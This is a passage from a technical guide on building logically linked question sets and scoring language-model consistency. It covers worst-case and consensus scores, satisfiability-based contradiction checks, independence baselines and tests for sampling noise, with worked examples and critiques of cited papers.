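| More | A more intense water cycle | More |
| Less | A more intense water cycle | Less |
| More | A less intense water cycle | Less |
| Less | A less intense water cycle | More |

All four answers depend on one belief about whether more water makes the cycle stronger or weaker. A model gets all four right if it holds the correct belief and all four wrong if it holds the opposite one, so Song and colleagues count a set as coherent in either case. Two of the 16 possible patterns pass, so a model that guesses at random would be coherent one time in eight. With two questions, it would be coherent half the time, so reports of coherence rates should include the set sizes.

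This method takes almost no work, but questions that differ by only two words may not be logically related. It could put "more water in the ground" in the same set as "more water in the air". A model could be right about one and wrong about the other without contradicting itself, yet the set would still count as incoherent. A builder can avoid this by accepting only pairs whose differing words are on a list of opposites. The wording is also awkward, so the prompt has to explain that if less water leads to a less intense cycle, the answer to the last question in the table is "more".

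*Exploring Contrast Consistency of Open-Domain Question Answering Systems on Minimally Edited Questions* (2023) compares closely related questions from an existing dataset, AmbigQA, with ones generated using GPT. The AmbigQA questions mostly add a detail to the original question. The generated questions are closer to their originals, and 22.5% of the edits replace a word with its opposite. Most of their answers came from strict text matching against candidate answers from two sources, so each generated question has fewer accepted answers.

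### Generating statements from a graph

Chen et al. (2026), in *LogiConBench*, generate statements together with the logical relations between them. Their program starts from a simple statement p and adds "not p", "p and q" and "p or q". It links them in a graph where "p and q" implies p, p implies "p or q", and p excludes "not p". (The paper prints these implications backwards.) Each new statement can be extended in the same way, so the graph can grow without limit.

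The program then picks two to five statements that lie close together in the graph, finds a path of links between them, and tries combinations of true and false for the statements along the path. If X implies Y, X cannot be true while Y is false. If X excludes Y, exactly one of them is true. The program counts the combinations that break no link as consistent.

One example in *LogiConBench* (2026) has the statements "p or not u", p, and "s and not p". Let p be "it is raining", u "the shop is open" and s "it is windy". There are 2³ = 8 combinations:

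| It is raining or the shop is not open | It is raining | It is windy and not raining | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | No, the last two conflict |
| True | True | False | Yes |
| True | False | True | Yes |
| True | False | False | Yes |
| False | True | True | No, the last two conflict |
| False | True | False | No, rain makes the first one true |
| False | False | True | Yes |
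| False | False | False | Yes |

Five combinations are possible. The paper also counts five, but it wrongly accepts false–true–false, which violates its own rules, and wrongly rejects true–false–false, which describes a calm, dry day with the shop closed. The error may be only in the printed example, but it would be safer to recompute the labels before relying on them.

Checking links one at a time can also miss contradictions. Suppose "it is raining" is true, "it is raining and windy" is false, and "it is not raining or it is windy" is true. Every link on the path between these statements holds, but the first and third together imply that it is windy, so the second cannot be false. A full truth table catches this. LogiConBench draws its simple statements from a list of eight, so the table needs at most 2⁸ = 256 rows, which a computer can check almost instantly.

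The program turns formulas into English with templates and random dictionary words, which produces phrases few people would use, such as "It is not the case that the following holds". The statements also have no right answers on their own, so a tester has to supply facts, such as whether it is raining, to make an answer key for the question set. If it is dry and windy and the shop is open, the right answers for the three statements in the table are "no", "no" and "yes".

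### Judging statements and answering questions

LogiConBench's two main tasks give a model statements instead of such questions, and ask it either to judge whether a given combination of true and false is contradictory or to list every possible combination. This tests whether the model can judge consistency, but a worst-case score depends on the model's own answers to the questions. To obtain these, the tester should ask each question in a separate conversation, so that the model cannot adjust its answer to fit earlier ones, and then compare the answers with the key.

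Song and colleagues asked GPT-4o the WIQA questions separately, checked by rule whether its answers were coherent, and then asked it to judge the same answers. It correctly classified 79.6% of the coherent sets but only 39.2% of the incoherent ones.

When a program can check the answers directly, a rule or a solver is therefore better than a model. According to *Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles* (2026), models also become less reliable at judging a whole set of statements at once as the set grows. Judging the statements in pairs instead would miss conflicts like the one between the three statements about the train.

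### Checking the sets before use

First, people who have not seen the answer key should answer each question, both on its own and alongside the rest of its set, as in the work on BoolQ. Gu and Chen checked all their base questions by hand before adding the rewrites, then checked the sets again. They did not measure how often two people agreed, and the problems in their published examples suggest that outside readers would have helped.

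A solver can then confirm that a rewrite is equivalent to its original or is its exact negation. But it checks only the formula, and the English may mean something else. In a prompt that Song and colleagues used to generate negations, one example turns "A school is hosting an event" into "No school is not hosting an event", which means that every school is hosting one. A solver given the formula "not h" would not detect this error. It is safer to have someone translate the finished English back into a formula without seeing the intended one, and then compare the two.

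Automatic rewriting needs particular care because it can change a question's meaning. *FormInv*, a method for testing models on reworded mathematical problems, found that 47% of its own generated rewordings that varied connectives (words such as "and" or "if") had the wrong meaning. It found errors by looking for answers on which most models agreed, at a cost of less than $10. Such agreement is a good reason to have a person check a question, but not enough reason to delete it, because models can make the same mistake, and deleting those questions would hide failures that the test is meant to find.

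Finally, someone should read each set as a whole to check that the right answers are not all the same, that each rewrite matches its label, and that no answer depends on an idiom or an unstated assumption. Checking a sample of single questions is less thorough. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Consistency of Commonsense in Large Language Models*, generated 39,000 question sets from a database of everyday knowledge. A student found 94 of 100 sampled questions readable, and one of the researchers answered another 100 with 87% accuracy. A tester needs to know whether the researcher or the answer key was wrong in each of the other 13 cases.

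### Choosing a method

| Method | Wording | Answer key | Scale and cost | Can a failure be traced to one operation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human edits | Natural | As good as the readers' agreement | Thousands of questions, at about $0.20 per edit plus the originals | Only if editors record each change |
| Rewriting by rule | Often stilted | Certain if the English matches the formula | Cheap to generate, slow to check | Yes, if each rewrite changes one thing |
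| Grouping existing questions | As in the source | As good as the source's key | Almost free, but limited by the source | Sometimes, from the words that differ |
| Generating from a graph | Artificial | Certain for the formulas after a full truth table | Practically unlimited | Rarely, since several relations combine |

Human edits are best for estimating how a system will respond to ordinary users. Rewriting by rule is better for finding which logical operation causes failures, provided that every set applies the operation in the same place and the wording is unambiguous. It also helps to include a plain paraphrase of each base question, about as long as the logical rewrite. If a model fails on the paraphrase as often as on the contrapositive, the contrapositive is probably not the cause.

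## Scoring a question set

A tester computes a worst-case score by grading each answer and then combining the grades within each set. The following example, based on the pianist example, illustrates most of the definitions. Q1 asks for pianists born in Paris, Q2 for classical pianists born in Paris, and Q3 for classical pianists born elsewhere. The letters A to G stand for people.

| Question | Answer key | Model's answer | Names in both | Set F1 |
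|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | A, B, C, D | A, B, C | 3 | 2 × 3 / (3 + 4) = 0.857 |
| Q2 | A, B | A, B, D | 2 | 2 × 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.8 |
| Q3 | E, F, G | E, C | 1 | 2 × 1 / (2 + 3) = 0.4 |

The mean of the three grades is 0.686 and the lowest is 0.4, so the drop is 0.286.

### Taking the lowest grade

Write s_ij for the grade of question j in set i, and N for the number of sets. The worst-case score is

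(1/N) × Σ_i min_j s_ij,

which is the lowest grade in each set, averaged over the sets. Any grade from 0 to 1 will do. Zhong and colleagues used set F1 and exact match when the system chose from 100 candidates, and precision at 10 when it had to find the names itself. Under exact match, all three answers in the example score 0, and the worst-case score is the all-correct rate.

Set F1 needs an extra rule when the key and the answer are both empty, because the formula then divides zero by zero. The sensible grade is 1, since the model was right that nobody qualifies.

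Precision at 10 is the share of right names among the first ten that the model gives. Zhong and colleagues chose it because some lists are too long to give in full, and because someone who asks for British footballers may only want a few examples. The paper gives no rule for answer keys with fewer than ten names, although the median key has only 11. At least three rules are possible, and they give very different results for the example:

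| Rule | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Minimum | Minimum for perfect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by ten | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Divide by the number of names given | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Stop at the length of the key, if it is under ten | 0.75 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |

Dividing by ten makes a perfect score impossible when the answer key has fewer than ten names. Dividing by the number of names given lets a model score 1 by giving a single correct name. Scoring only the first n names, where n is the number of names in the key, avoids both problems, though it ignores D, the wrong name at the end of the list for Q2. A tester can also leave out questions with fewer than ten right answers.

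Research on retrievers, the programs that fetch texts for a query, uses the same minimum under the name Robustness@k. In *INSTRUCTIR*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2024) combined each query with several instructions about the searcher's job, situation or purpose, so that the right text changed with the instruction. They graded each ranking by nDCG@k, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant texts are near the top of the first k results. Robustness@k is the lowest nDCG@k for each query across its instructions, averaged over the queries. Oh and colleagues name RoMQA as an inspiration, and *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (2026) still uses the measure. In Robustness@k, k is the number of results that count, whereas in the consensus score, which comes next, it is a number of questions.

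### The consensus score

The all-correct rate gives the same score, 0, to a set with four right answers out of five and to a set with none. Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, defined a more gradual score for questions about images, each of which people had reworded three times. The consensus score CS(k) is the share of subsets of k questions in which every answer is right. If c of the n answers in a set are right,

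CS(k) = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With four of five answers right, the scores are:

| k | Subsets of k questions | Subsets with every answer right | CS(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

CS(k) is the chance that a user who picks k different questions from the set at random gets only right answers. CS(1) is the share of right answers in the set. When k equals the size of the set, CS(k) is 1 if every answer is right and 0 otherwise. Averaging this value over the sets gives the all-correct rate.

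As k rises, each fall in the curve is no larger than the one before. Each fall is the chance that k answers are right and one further answer is wrong, which cannot become more likely as k grows. Readers can use this to check published scores. For MUTAN, an early model for questions about images, Shah and colleagues report 56.68%, 43.63%, 38.94% and 32.76% for k from 1 to 4. The falls are 13.1, 4.7 and 6.2 points. Because the third fall is larger than the second, the four scores cannot all be correct if every set has four questions, as the dataset's totals imply (162,016 questions on 40,504 images).

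*τ-bench* (2024), a test of AI agents in tasks such as customer service, applies the same formula to repeated attempts at one task to estimate the chance that k new attempts would all succeed, and calls the result pass^k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that the subset formula is right on average, whereas the simpler (c/n)^k tends to be too high. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), another test of agents, still reports (c/n)^k because the subset formula gives 0 whenever fewer than k attempts succeed.

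A question set with one wrong answer out of five should score 0, because the model did not get all five right. The simpler formula would give it (4/5)^5, or about 0.33, because it effectively allows the same question to be counted more than once, so a model can get credit for answering an easy question correctly twice.

### Partial credit and sets of unequal size

CS(k) requires a decision on what counts as right. Shah and colleagues accepted any answer that earned some credit under their usual marking. With lists, it is better to keep the partial credit and average the lowest grade over all subsets of k questions. Sort the grades in a set from lowest to highest, s₁ to sₙ. The average minimum is

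M(k) = [C(n−1, k−1) s₁ + C(n−2, k−1) s₂ + … + C(k−1, k−1) sₙ₋ₖ₊₁] / C(n, k).

A grade is the lowest in a subset when the other k − 1 grades come from those above it in the sorted list. The lowest grade has n − 1 grades above it, so it is the minimum in C(n−1, k−1) subsets. *ProofOptimizer* (2025), which is about shortening computer-checked proofs, derives the matching formula for the average maximum and gets the minimum by reversing the signs of the scores. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) also counts subsets without repetition to get an unbiased estimate.

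In the example, M(1) is the mean, 0.686. The three pairs of questions have minimums of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, so M(2) is 0.533. M(3) is the overall minimum, 0.4. When every grade is 0 or 1, M(k) equals CS(k).

Fixing k makes it possible to compare sets of different sizes. Suppose another set has five questions, with grades of 0.3, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. Its minimum is 0.3, which is lower than the 0.4 of the three-question set. But it also had two more chances to include a bad answer. With k = 3,

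M(3) = (6 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.8) / 10 = 0.5,

so on equal terms the five-question set did better. The tester should choose a k no larger than the smallest set, or else leave out the sets that are too small.

Even with k fixed, the scores of two individual sets of different sizes are not exactly comparable. CS(2) is 6/45, or 0.13, when four of ten answers are right, but 0.10 when two of five are right, although the share of right answers is 40% in both. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) shows a similar effect for the chance of at least one success in five, which is 0.976 for four passes in ten and 1 for two in five. These differences average out over many sets if each set's questions are drawn at random from all those the builder could have asked, but not if the larger sets also contain harder questions.

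### The objection to the minimum

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Content Relevance*, object that one unusually bad result decides the whole of Robustness@k for a query, and that the other results then make no difference. Their example compares a group of results graded 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with a much better group that gets the same score. They print the better group's grades as 0.9 four times, which would give it a minimum of 0.9, so the last grade was presumably meant to be 0.2. With that correction, the objection holds:

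| Grades | Mean, M(1) | M(2) | M(3) | Minimum, M(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.2 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.2 |

Whether the tie is a fault depends on the use. Both systems fail someone who needs all four results to be good. But the single bad grade could also come from an error in the answer key or a chance mistake, and the minimum can't reveal this. One of the measures that Zhou and colleagues propose instead, the Strict Instruction Compliance Ratio, is just as strict. It gives credit only if a document moves up in both rank and score when an instruction calls for it, and down in both when an instruction excludes it.

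The mean has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't show how the errors are spread. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (Goliakova, Renard and colleagues, 2025) tests models on multiple-choice questions with the options in different orders. Its "worst accuracy" counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every order tested.

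One study tested ten models on 17 tasks to see whether a few orders could represent all of them. Worst accuracy on a few orders was closely related to how often the models changed their answers across all the orders (R² above 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit). This supports using worst accuracy as a measure of reliability, though only for one question shown in different ways.

The best reply to the objection is to report the mean, the minimum and the CS(k) curve together, replacing CS(k) with M(k) when answers earn partial credit. This makes the difference between the two groups in the table visible. If all sets are the same size and the CS(k) curve falls in equal steps, each partly right set has only one wrong answer, and those answers and their keys are worth checking by hand.

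### Averaging over sets or over questions

The worst-case score counts each set once, whatever its size. The per-question score must also weight sets equally, or the drop between the two scores will partly reflect the difference in weighting. Suppose a system answers all three questions in one set correctly and all five in another wrongly. Its average over the eight questions is 3/8, or 0.375, but its worst-case score is the average of 1 and 0, or 0.5. The drop would then be −0.125, which makes no sense because the lowest score in a set cannot exceed the set's mean.

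Averaging within each set first, and then across the sets, fixes this. Both scores in the example are then 0.5, and the drop is 0. *FollowIR* (2024), a test of whether retrievers follow instructions, similarly averages within each query first because some queries have more relevant documents than others. A tester can give larger sets more weight, but must then also weight each set's minimum score by its number of questions.

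CS(k) is scored for each set and then averaged across sets. If a system answers five of five questions correctly in one set and three of five in another, CS(5) is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Raising the overall accuracy of 0.8 to the fifth power gives 0.33, the independence baseline, which is useful for comparison but is not the system's score.

Margins of error should also be calculated with the question set as the unit. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu, an agent made 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks. The standard error of its average success rate was 0.073 when they grouped the attempts by task, but 0.025 when they treated all 400 as unrelated. Extra attempts at the same tasks provide little evidence about how the agent would do on other tasks. Likewise, five questions about Parisian pianists provide less evidence about a system than five questions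 on unrelated subjects.

### Finding contradictions without an answer key

None of these scores shows that the model's answers to Q1, Q2 and Q3 contradict each other. To find the contradictions, a tester needs only the three lists and the relations between the questions. Everyone on the list for Q2 should also be on the list for Q1, but D is only on the list for Q2. Nobody should be on the lists for both Q1 and Q3, but C is. (The first check assumes complete lists, but the second does not.)

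Replacing C with D in the model's answer to Q1 removes both contradictions. The lists become {A, B, D}, {A, B, D} and {E, C}, which could all be true together, although the model is still wrong about C and D. The new answer to Q1 still has three of the four right names, so its set F1 stays at 0.857, and the mean and minimum do not change either.

Comparing answers two at a time was enough here, but it misses conflicts like the one between the three statements about the train. With a longer chain, even checking every group of three can fail. Take a model's answers to four questions about a pianist:

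- Was she born in Montmartre? Yes. (P)
- If she was born in Montmartre, was she born in Paris? Yes. (P implies Q)
- If she was born in Paris, was she born in France? Yes. (Q implies R)
- Was she born in France? No. (not R)

The first three answers imply that she was born in France, so all four cannot be true. Yet any three of them can, and therefore any two. The table gives a way to make the other three true when one is left out:

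| Answer left out | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | false | false | false |
| P implies Q | true | false | false |
| Q implies R | true | true | false |
| not R | true | true | true |

Only a check of all four answers together finds the contradiction. Logicians call a coherent set of statements satisfiable.

Salla and colleagues define several measures based on such a check. Some add the answers one at a time, in the order of the questions.

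| Measure | Definition | Q1 to Q3 | Montmartre set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of coherent sets | Share of sets whose answers are jointly satisfiable | 0 | 0 |
| Prefix measure | Share of steps at which the answers so far are satisfiable | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Contradiction density | Share of steps at which satisfiable answers become unsatisfiable | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Revision cost | Fewest answers that must change to restore coherence | 1 | 1 |

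Without repairs, a set can become unsatisfiable only once, because later answers cannot remove a contradiction. Contradiction density therefore does not count individual contradictions, and if all sets have n questions, it equals the share of incoherent sets divided by n. It is more informative when the system repairs each contradiction before moving on, because the set can then become unsatisfiable again.

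The prefix measure depends on the order of the questions. If two answers in a set of five contradict each other, the set scores 1/5 when they come first and 4/5 when one of them comes last. Depending on order is reasonable for a conversation, where an early contradiction can affect everything that follows. If the tester asks each question in a separate conversation, the order is arbitrary and the measure adds little.

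Revision cost is the most useful addition to the share of coherent sets, because it shows how far a set is from coherence. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) explains that it depends on the set's minimal unsatisfiable subsets. Each of these is a group of statements that cannot all be true, but could all be true if any one of them were removed. The repair with the lowest revision cost changes the smallest selection of statements that includes at least one from every such group. In the pianist example, the answers to Q1 and Q2 form one group and the answers to Q1 and Q3 form another, so changing the answer to Q1 is enough. In the Montmartre set, all four answers form a single group, so changing any one of them is enough.

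He and colleagues show that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large collection. Their method finds one conflicting group, rather than all of them, in each collection that a language model classifies as inconsistent. It then removes a small selection of statements that breaks the conflicts found, and repeats until the model detects no more inconsistency. Question sets are small enough to find the smallest repair exactly. For example, five answers have only 2⁵ = 32 subsets, and a solver can check them all.

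### Grading "cannot be determined"

Some questions have no definite answer, for example because the passage does not mention where a pianist was born. One option is to leave these out, as Khashabi and colleagues did when most of the people who checked a question said that the passage did not settle it. Keeping some is better if the test should reveal whether a model makes up answers. The right answer is then "cannot be determined", and "yes" and "no" are both wrong.

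If the answer key has a definite answer, "cannot be determined" counts as wrong in the all-correct rate. Salla and colleagues do not count it as a contradiction in their coherence measures, because it asserts neither the statement nor its negation. A model that always replies this way would therefore be useless but still count as coherent on every set. Salla and colleagues report how often models give this reply. In their tests of a repair method, the share stayed between 17% and 19%, so the models did not become more coherent by avoiding answers.

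They also compute an F1 score for "cannot be determined". It uses the set F1 formula, with the undetermined questions as the answer key and the questions to which the model gave this reply as the model's list. If two of ten questions are undetermined and the model gives this reply to six, including those two, the score is 2 × 2 / (6 + 2) = 0.5.

Treating "cannot be determined" as no claim is lenient. A model might say that a pianist was born in Paris, that Paris is in France, and that the passage does not settle whether she was born in France, even though its first two answers imply that she was. A stricter tester can run the solver twice for each "cannot be determined" reply, once with the statement added to the other answers and once with its negation added. If either set is unsatisfiable, the other answers settle the question, and the reply conflicts with them.

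When a question asks for a list, the scorer needs to treat an empty list differently from a refusal. An empty list is a claim that nobody qualifies, so it can contradict another answer. A refusal makes no claim, so it can't contradict anything, but it still scores 0 if the answer key contains any names.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* counts API errors and other system errors as failed attempts, which is defensible when each task has 20 attempts. In a worst-case score, however, a single lost connection would reduce a whole set's score to 0. It is better to ask the question again after a technical failure and report how often this was necessary, unless the test is also meant to measure how reliably the service runs.

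## How much of the drop chance and difficulty explain

Since the lowest score in a question set cannot exceed the set's average, almost any system that makes mistakes will show a drop. A 30-point drop means little unless the tester knows how large a drop the same number of errors would cause if they were spread randomly across the questions.

### The independence baseline

Suppose a system answers 90% of questions correctly and every set has four questions. If an error on one question makes an error on another neither more nor less likely, the chance of four right answers is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%. This is the independence baseline. It implies a drop of 24.4 points, although the errors have nothing to do with how the tester grouped the questions. For accuracy p and n questions, the baseline is pⁿ:

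| Per-question score | 2 questions | 4 questions | 5 questions | 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.0% | 96.1% | 95.1% | 90.4% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 81.5% | 77.4% | 59.9% |
| 90% | 81.0% | 65.6% | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| 80% | 64.0% | 41.0% | 32.8% | 10.7% |
| 60% | 36.0% | 13.0% | 7.8% | 0.6% |

As a system's accuracy improves, the expected drop first rises and then falls. With four questions, it is 44 points at 50% accuracy, 47 points at 63%, and 24 points at 90%. A weak model can therefore improve and still show a larger drop. Comparing each system with its own baseline is safer than comparing the drops of two systems directly.

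When some question types are harder than others, the baseline is the product of the accuracies on each type. If these are 99%, 95%, 90% and 76%, the average is still 90%, but the product is 64.3%. The product is never higher than the average raised to the power n, so using the average slightly overstates the baseline. If sets differ in size or in the types they contain, the tester should compute a baseline for each set and then average them.

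### The limits under any pattern of errors

Errors are rarely independent, but the all-correct rate must stay between two limits whatever pattern they follow. Write p₁ to pₙ for the accuracies on the n questions. Then

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ all-correct rate ≤ the smallest of p₁ to pₙ.

The lower limit on the share of sets answered entirely correctly comes from adding up the error rates. If four questions each have an error rate of 10%, at most 40% of sets can contain an error, so at least 60% are entirely correct. The upper limit is the accuracy on the hardest question, here 90%, because a set cannot be entirely correct if that question is answered wrong.

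The following table shows how 40 wrong answers could be distributed among 100 sets of four questions. Its fourth column uses a within-set correlation of 0.3, which the next part explains.

| Wrong answers in a set | Spread out as far as possible | Independent | Correlation of 0.3 | Gathered in the fewest sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 sets | 65.6 | 75.7 | 90 |
| 1 | 40 | 29.2 | 13.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 0 |
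| 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 10 |

The two limits resemble the imaginary systems described earlier, one with scattered errors and one with errors confined to a few subjects. The independence baseline is 5.6 points above the lower limit and 24.4 points below the upper one.

A single hard question type, perhaps the contrapositives, can also explain the entire drop of 30 points. If all 40 errors are on the fourth question in their sets, the accuracies are 100%, 100%, 100% and 60%. Both limits and the product of the accuracies are then 60%, so the way errors combine within sets adds nothing to the drop.

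### When errors gather in hard sets

In practice, errors tend to cluster. On 4,264 questions in their finance test, Zhang and colleagues expected about 45 errors shared between models if the models failed independently, and found 3.54 times as many. Some questions are hard for every model. Performance also varies by subject. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, divided 19 multiple-choice tests into subject areas and ran 36 models on them. The models performed substantially more evenly across subject areas on some tests than on others.

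A beta-binomial model describes this kind of gathering with two numbers. It assumes that each set has its own chance θ of a right answer, high for easy sets and low for hard ones, and that errors within a set are independent once θ is fixed. The values of θ follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives the conversion from a mean m and a within-set correlation ρ:

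α = m(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − m)(1 − ρ)/ρ.

A correlation of 0 means independent errors, and a correlation of 1 means that every set is entirely right or entirely wrong. The expected all-correct rate is a product of n fractions, which *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) uses for repeated runs of coding problems:

α/(α + β) × (α + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (α + n − 1)/(α + β + n − 1).

With a mean of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.3, α is 2.1 and β is 0.233. For four questions the fractions are 0.900, 0.930, 0.946 and 0.956, and their product is 75.7%. Each fraction is the chance that the next answer is right, given that all the earlier ones were. The fractions rise because each right answer is evidence that the set is easy.

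To estimate the correlation, a tester can use the consensus score CS(2), the chance that two different questions from a set are both answered correctly:

ρ = (CS(2) − m²) / (m(1 − m)).

If CS(2) is 0.837 and m is 0.9, the ratio is 0.027/0.09 = 0.3. The tester can then compare the model's predictions for CS(3) and CS(4) with the observed scores. A poor match means the beta distribution has the wrong shape for these sets.

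This estimate assumes that the question types are about equally hard. When they are not, a chance-corrected measure of agreement works better. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) uses one such measure, κ, to test whether vision models and people fail on the same images. For question sets, agreement between two question types, such as originals and their contrapositives, is how often a system gets both questions right or both wrong. If the accuracies on the two types are a and b, the agreement expected by chance is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which is 90.5% when both accuracies are 95%. An observed agreement of 95% then gives κ = (0.95 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) = 0.47, where 0 means independence and 1 means perfect agreement.

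If errors are independent within each set and the questions in a set are equally hard, differences in difficulty between sets can only raise the all-correct rate above pⁿ. They therefore cannot explain an observed rate below pⁿ.

A rate equal to the baseline doesn't show that a model is consistent either. If each pair contains a yes-or-no question and its exact negation, a coherent model gets both right or both wrong, so its all-correct rate equals its accuracy. A model with 90% accuracy and independent errors gets exactly one of the two wrong, and so contradicts itself, in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs. Chance can explain the size of a drop, in that accuracy alone would have predicted it, but the model still contradicts itself.

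### When a bias spreads the errors out

When each pair has one "yes" answer and one "no" answer, a model that always answers "yes" gets 50% of the questions right but 0% of the pairs, compared with an independence baseline of 25%. Its errors never fall in the same pair, so its pair score is at the lower limit for a model with 50% accuracy. The within-set correlation is −1, which the beta-binomial model cannot represent because α and β would have to be negative.

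When the questions are split by their right answer, the model gets 100% of the "yes" questions and 0% of the others right. The product is 0%, as observed. The same split works for milder cases. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the pairs and says "yes" to everything else. It gets 80% of the questions and 60% of the pairs right. The simple baseline is 0.8², or 64%, so the pairs look slightly worse than chance. The accuracies by right answer are 100% and 60%, which give a baseline of 60%. This equals the pair accuracy, so the leaning toward "yes" explains the whole drop.

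### Shuffling scores between sets

The formula pⁿ only works for answers that are either right or wrong. For list answers that can earn partial credit, the tester can instead shuffle the scores randomly among the sets, exchanging only scores for questions of the same type and keeping each set the same size. The tester recomputes the worst-case score after each of a few thousand shuffles, then sees where the real worst-case score falls among the results.

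A test with three sets of two questions is small enough to list every rearrangement. The first questions in the three sets score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the second questions score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2.

| Scores of the second questions | Lowest score in each set | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 (as observed) | 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.43 |
| 0.5, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.43 |
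| 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.37 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.33 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.33 |

The per-question score is 0.55 in every row. The average worst-case score is 0.40, so the expected drop is 0.15, but the observed drop is 0.05. Low scores cluster in the same sets here, though three sets are far too few to prove anything.

The method is quite sensitive on a test of realistic size because it holds the per-question scores fixed. With 100 sets of four questions and ten errors on each question type, about 95% of shuffles give an all-correct rate between 62% and 69%, so an observed rate of 76% would be well outside the range expected by chance.

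The types should at least separate negated questions from positive ones, and questions with different right answers or very different numbers of right answers. If large sets also contain harder questions, scores should only move between sets of the same size.

Shuffling breaks up everything the questions in a set have in common, so it can't distinguish the effect of a shared belief from that of a shared hard topic. To do that, the tester needs control sets whose questions share a topic but have answers that don't depend on each other. A control set might contain questions about musicians from the same city, of the same types as in the real sets. If errors cluster just as much in the control sets, the topic is probably responsible.

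### Running a trivial answerer

The next check is to score a program that ignores the content of the questions. It might always answer "yes", pick options at random, or return every candidate on the list. If a model's all-correct rate is no higher than such a program can reach, that rate is not evidence of knowledge.

Cho and Watson (2025), in *MultiQ&A*, had GPT-3.5-turbo reword each question five times and answer all six versions. They calculate that guessing at random among k options on each version would get all six right with probability (1/k)⁶, which is 0.02% for four options. A better floor for reworded questions is the 25% chance of getting all six right by guessing once and repeating that guess, since the right answer never changes.

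Because set F1 gives partial credit, a trivial program can get a higher worst-case score than the model. In the pianist example used to define the scores, suppose the only candidates are the seven people mentioned, and a program lists all seven for each of the three questions. Its answers are contradictory, since they imply that all seven people were born both in Paris and elsewhere. Its set F1 scores are still 0.73, 0.44 and 0.6. Their mean is 0.59, below the model's 0.69, but their minimum is 0.44, above the model's 0.4.

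### Asking the same question again

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If a model has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly, it will answer all five questions in a set correctly 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, of the time. More than a fifth of sets will therefore fail because of sampling noise alone.

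To measure this noise, the tester asks every question perhaps ten times, each time in a new conversation, and records the share of right answers. Multiplying the shares within each set and averaging over the sets estimates the all-correct rate of a single run. The tester then calculates a second all-correct rate using only the most frequent answer to each question. If the model is right 95% of the time on each of a set's five questions, the single-run rate for that set is 77.4%, but the most frequent answers should all be right. If it always gets one question wrong, both rates are 0. The gap between the two rates is a rough estimate of how much of the drop comes from noise, because a question that the model gets right 40% of the time may count as wrong in the second rate.

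Small models are noisy by this standard. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, asked open models the same multiple-choice questions ten times, and found that small ones typically answer between 50% and 85% of the questions consistently. An earlier version of the study, *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), counts a question as consistent if the model picks the same option at least nine times out of ten. It gives these results for MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge:

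| Model | Temperature | Average accuracy | Consistent | Consistent and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 64.5% | 79% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 61.6% | 50% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 80.5% | 98% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 80.5% | 94% | 16% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 0.3 | 82.6% | 96% | 15% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 1.0 | 82.3% | 87% | 10% |

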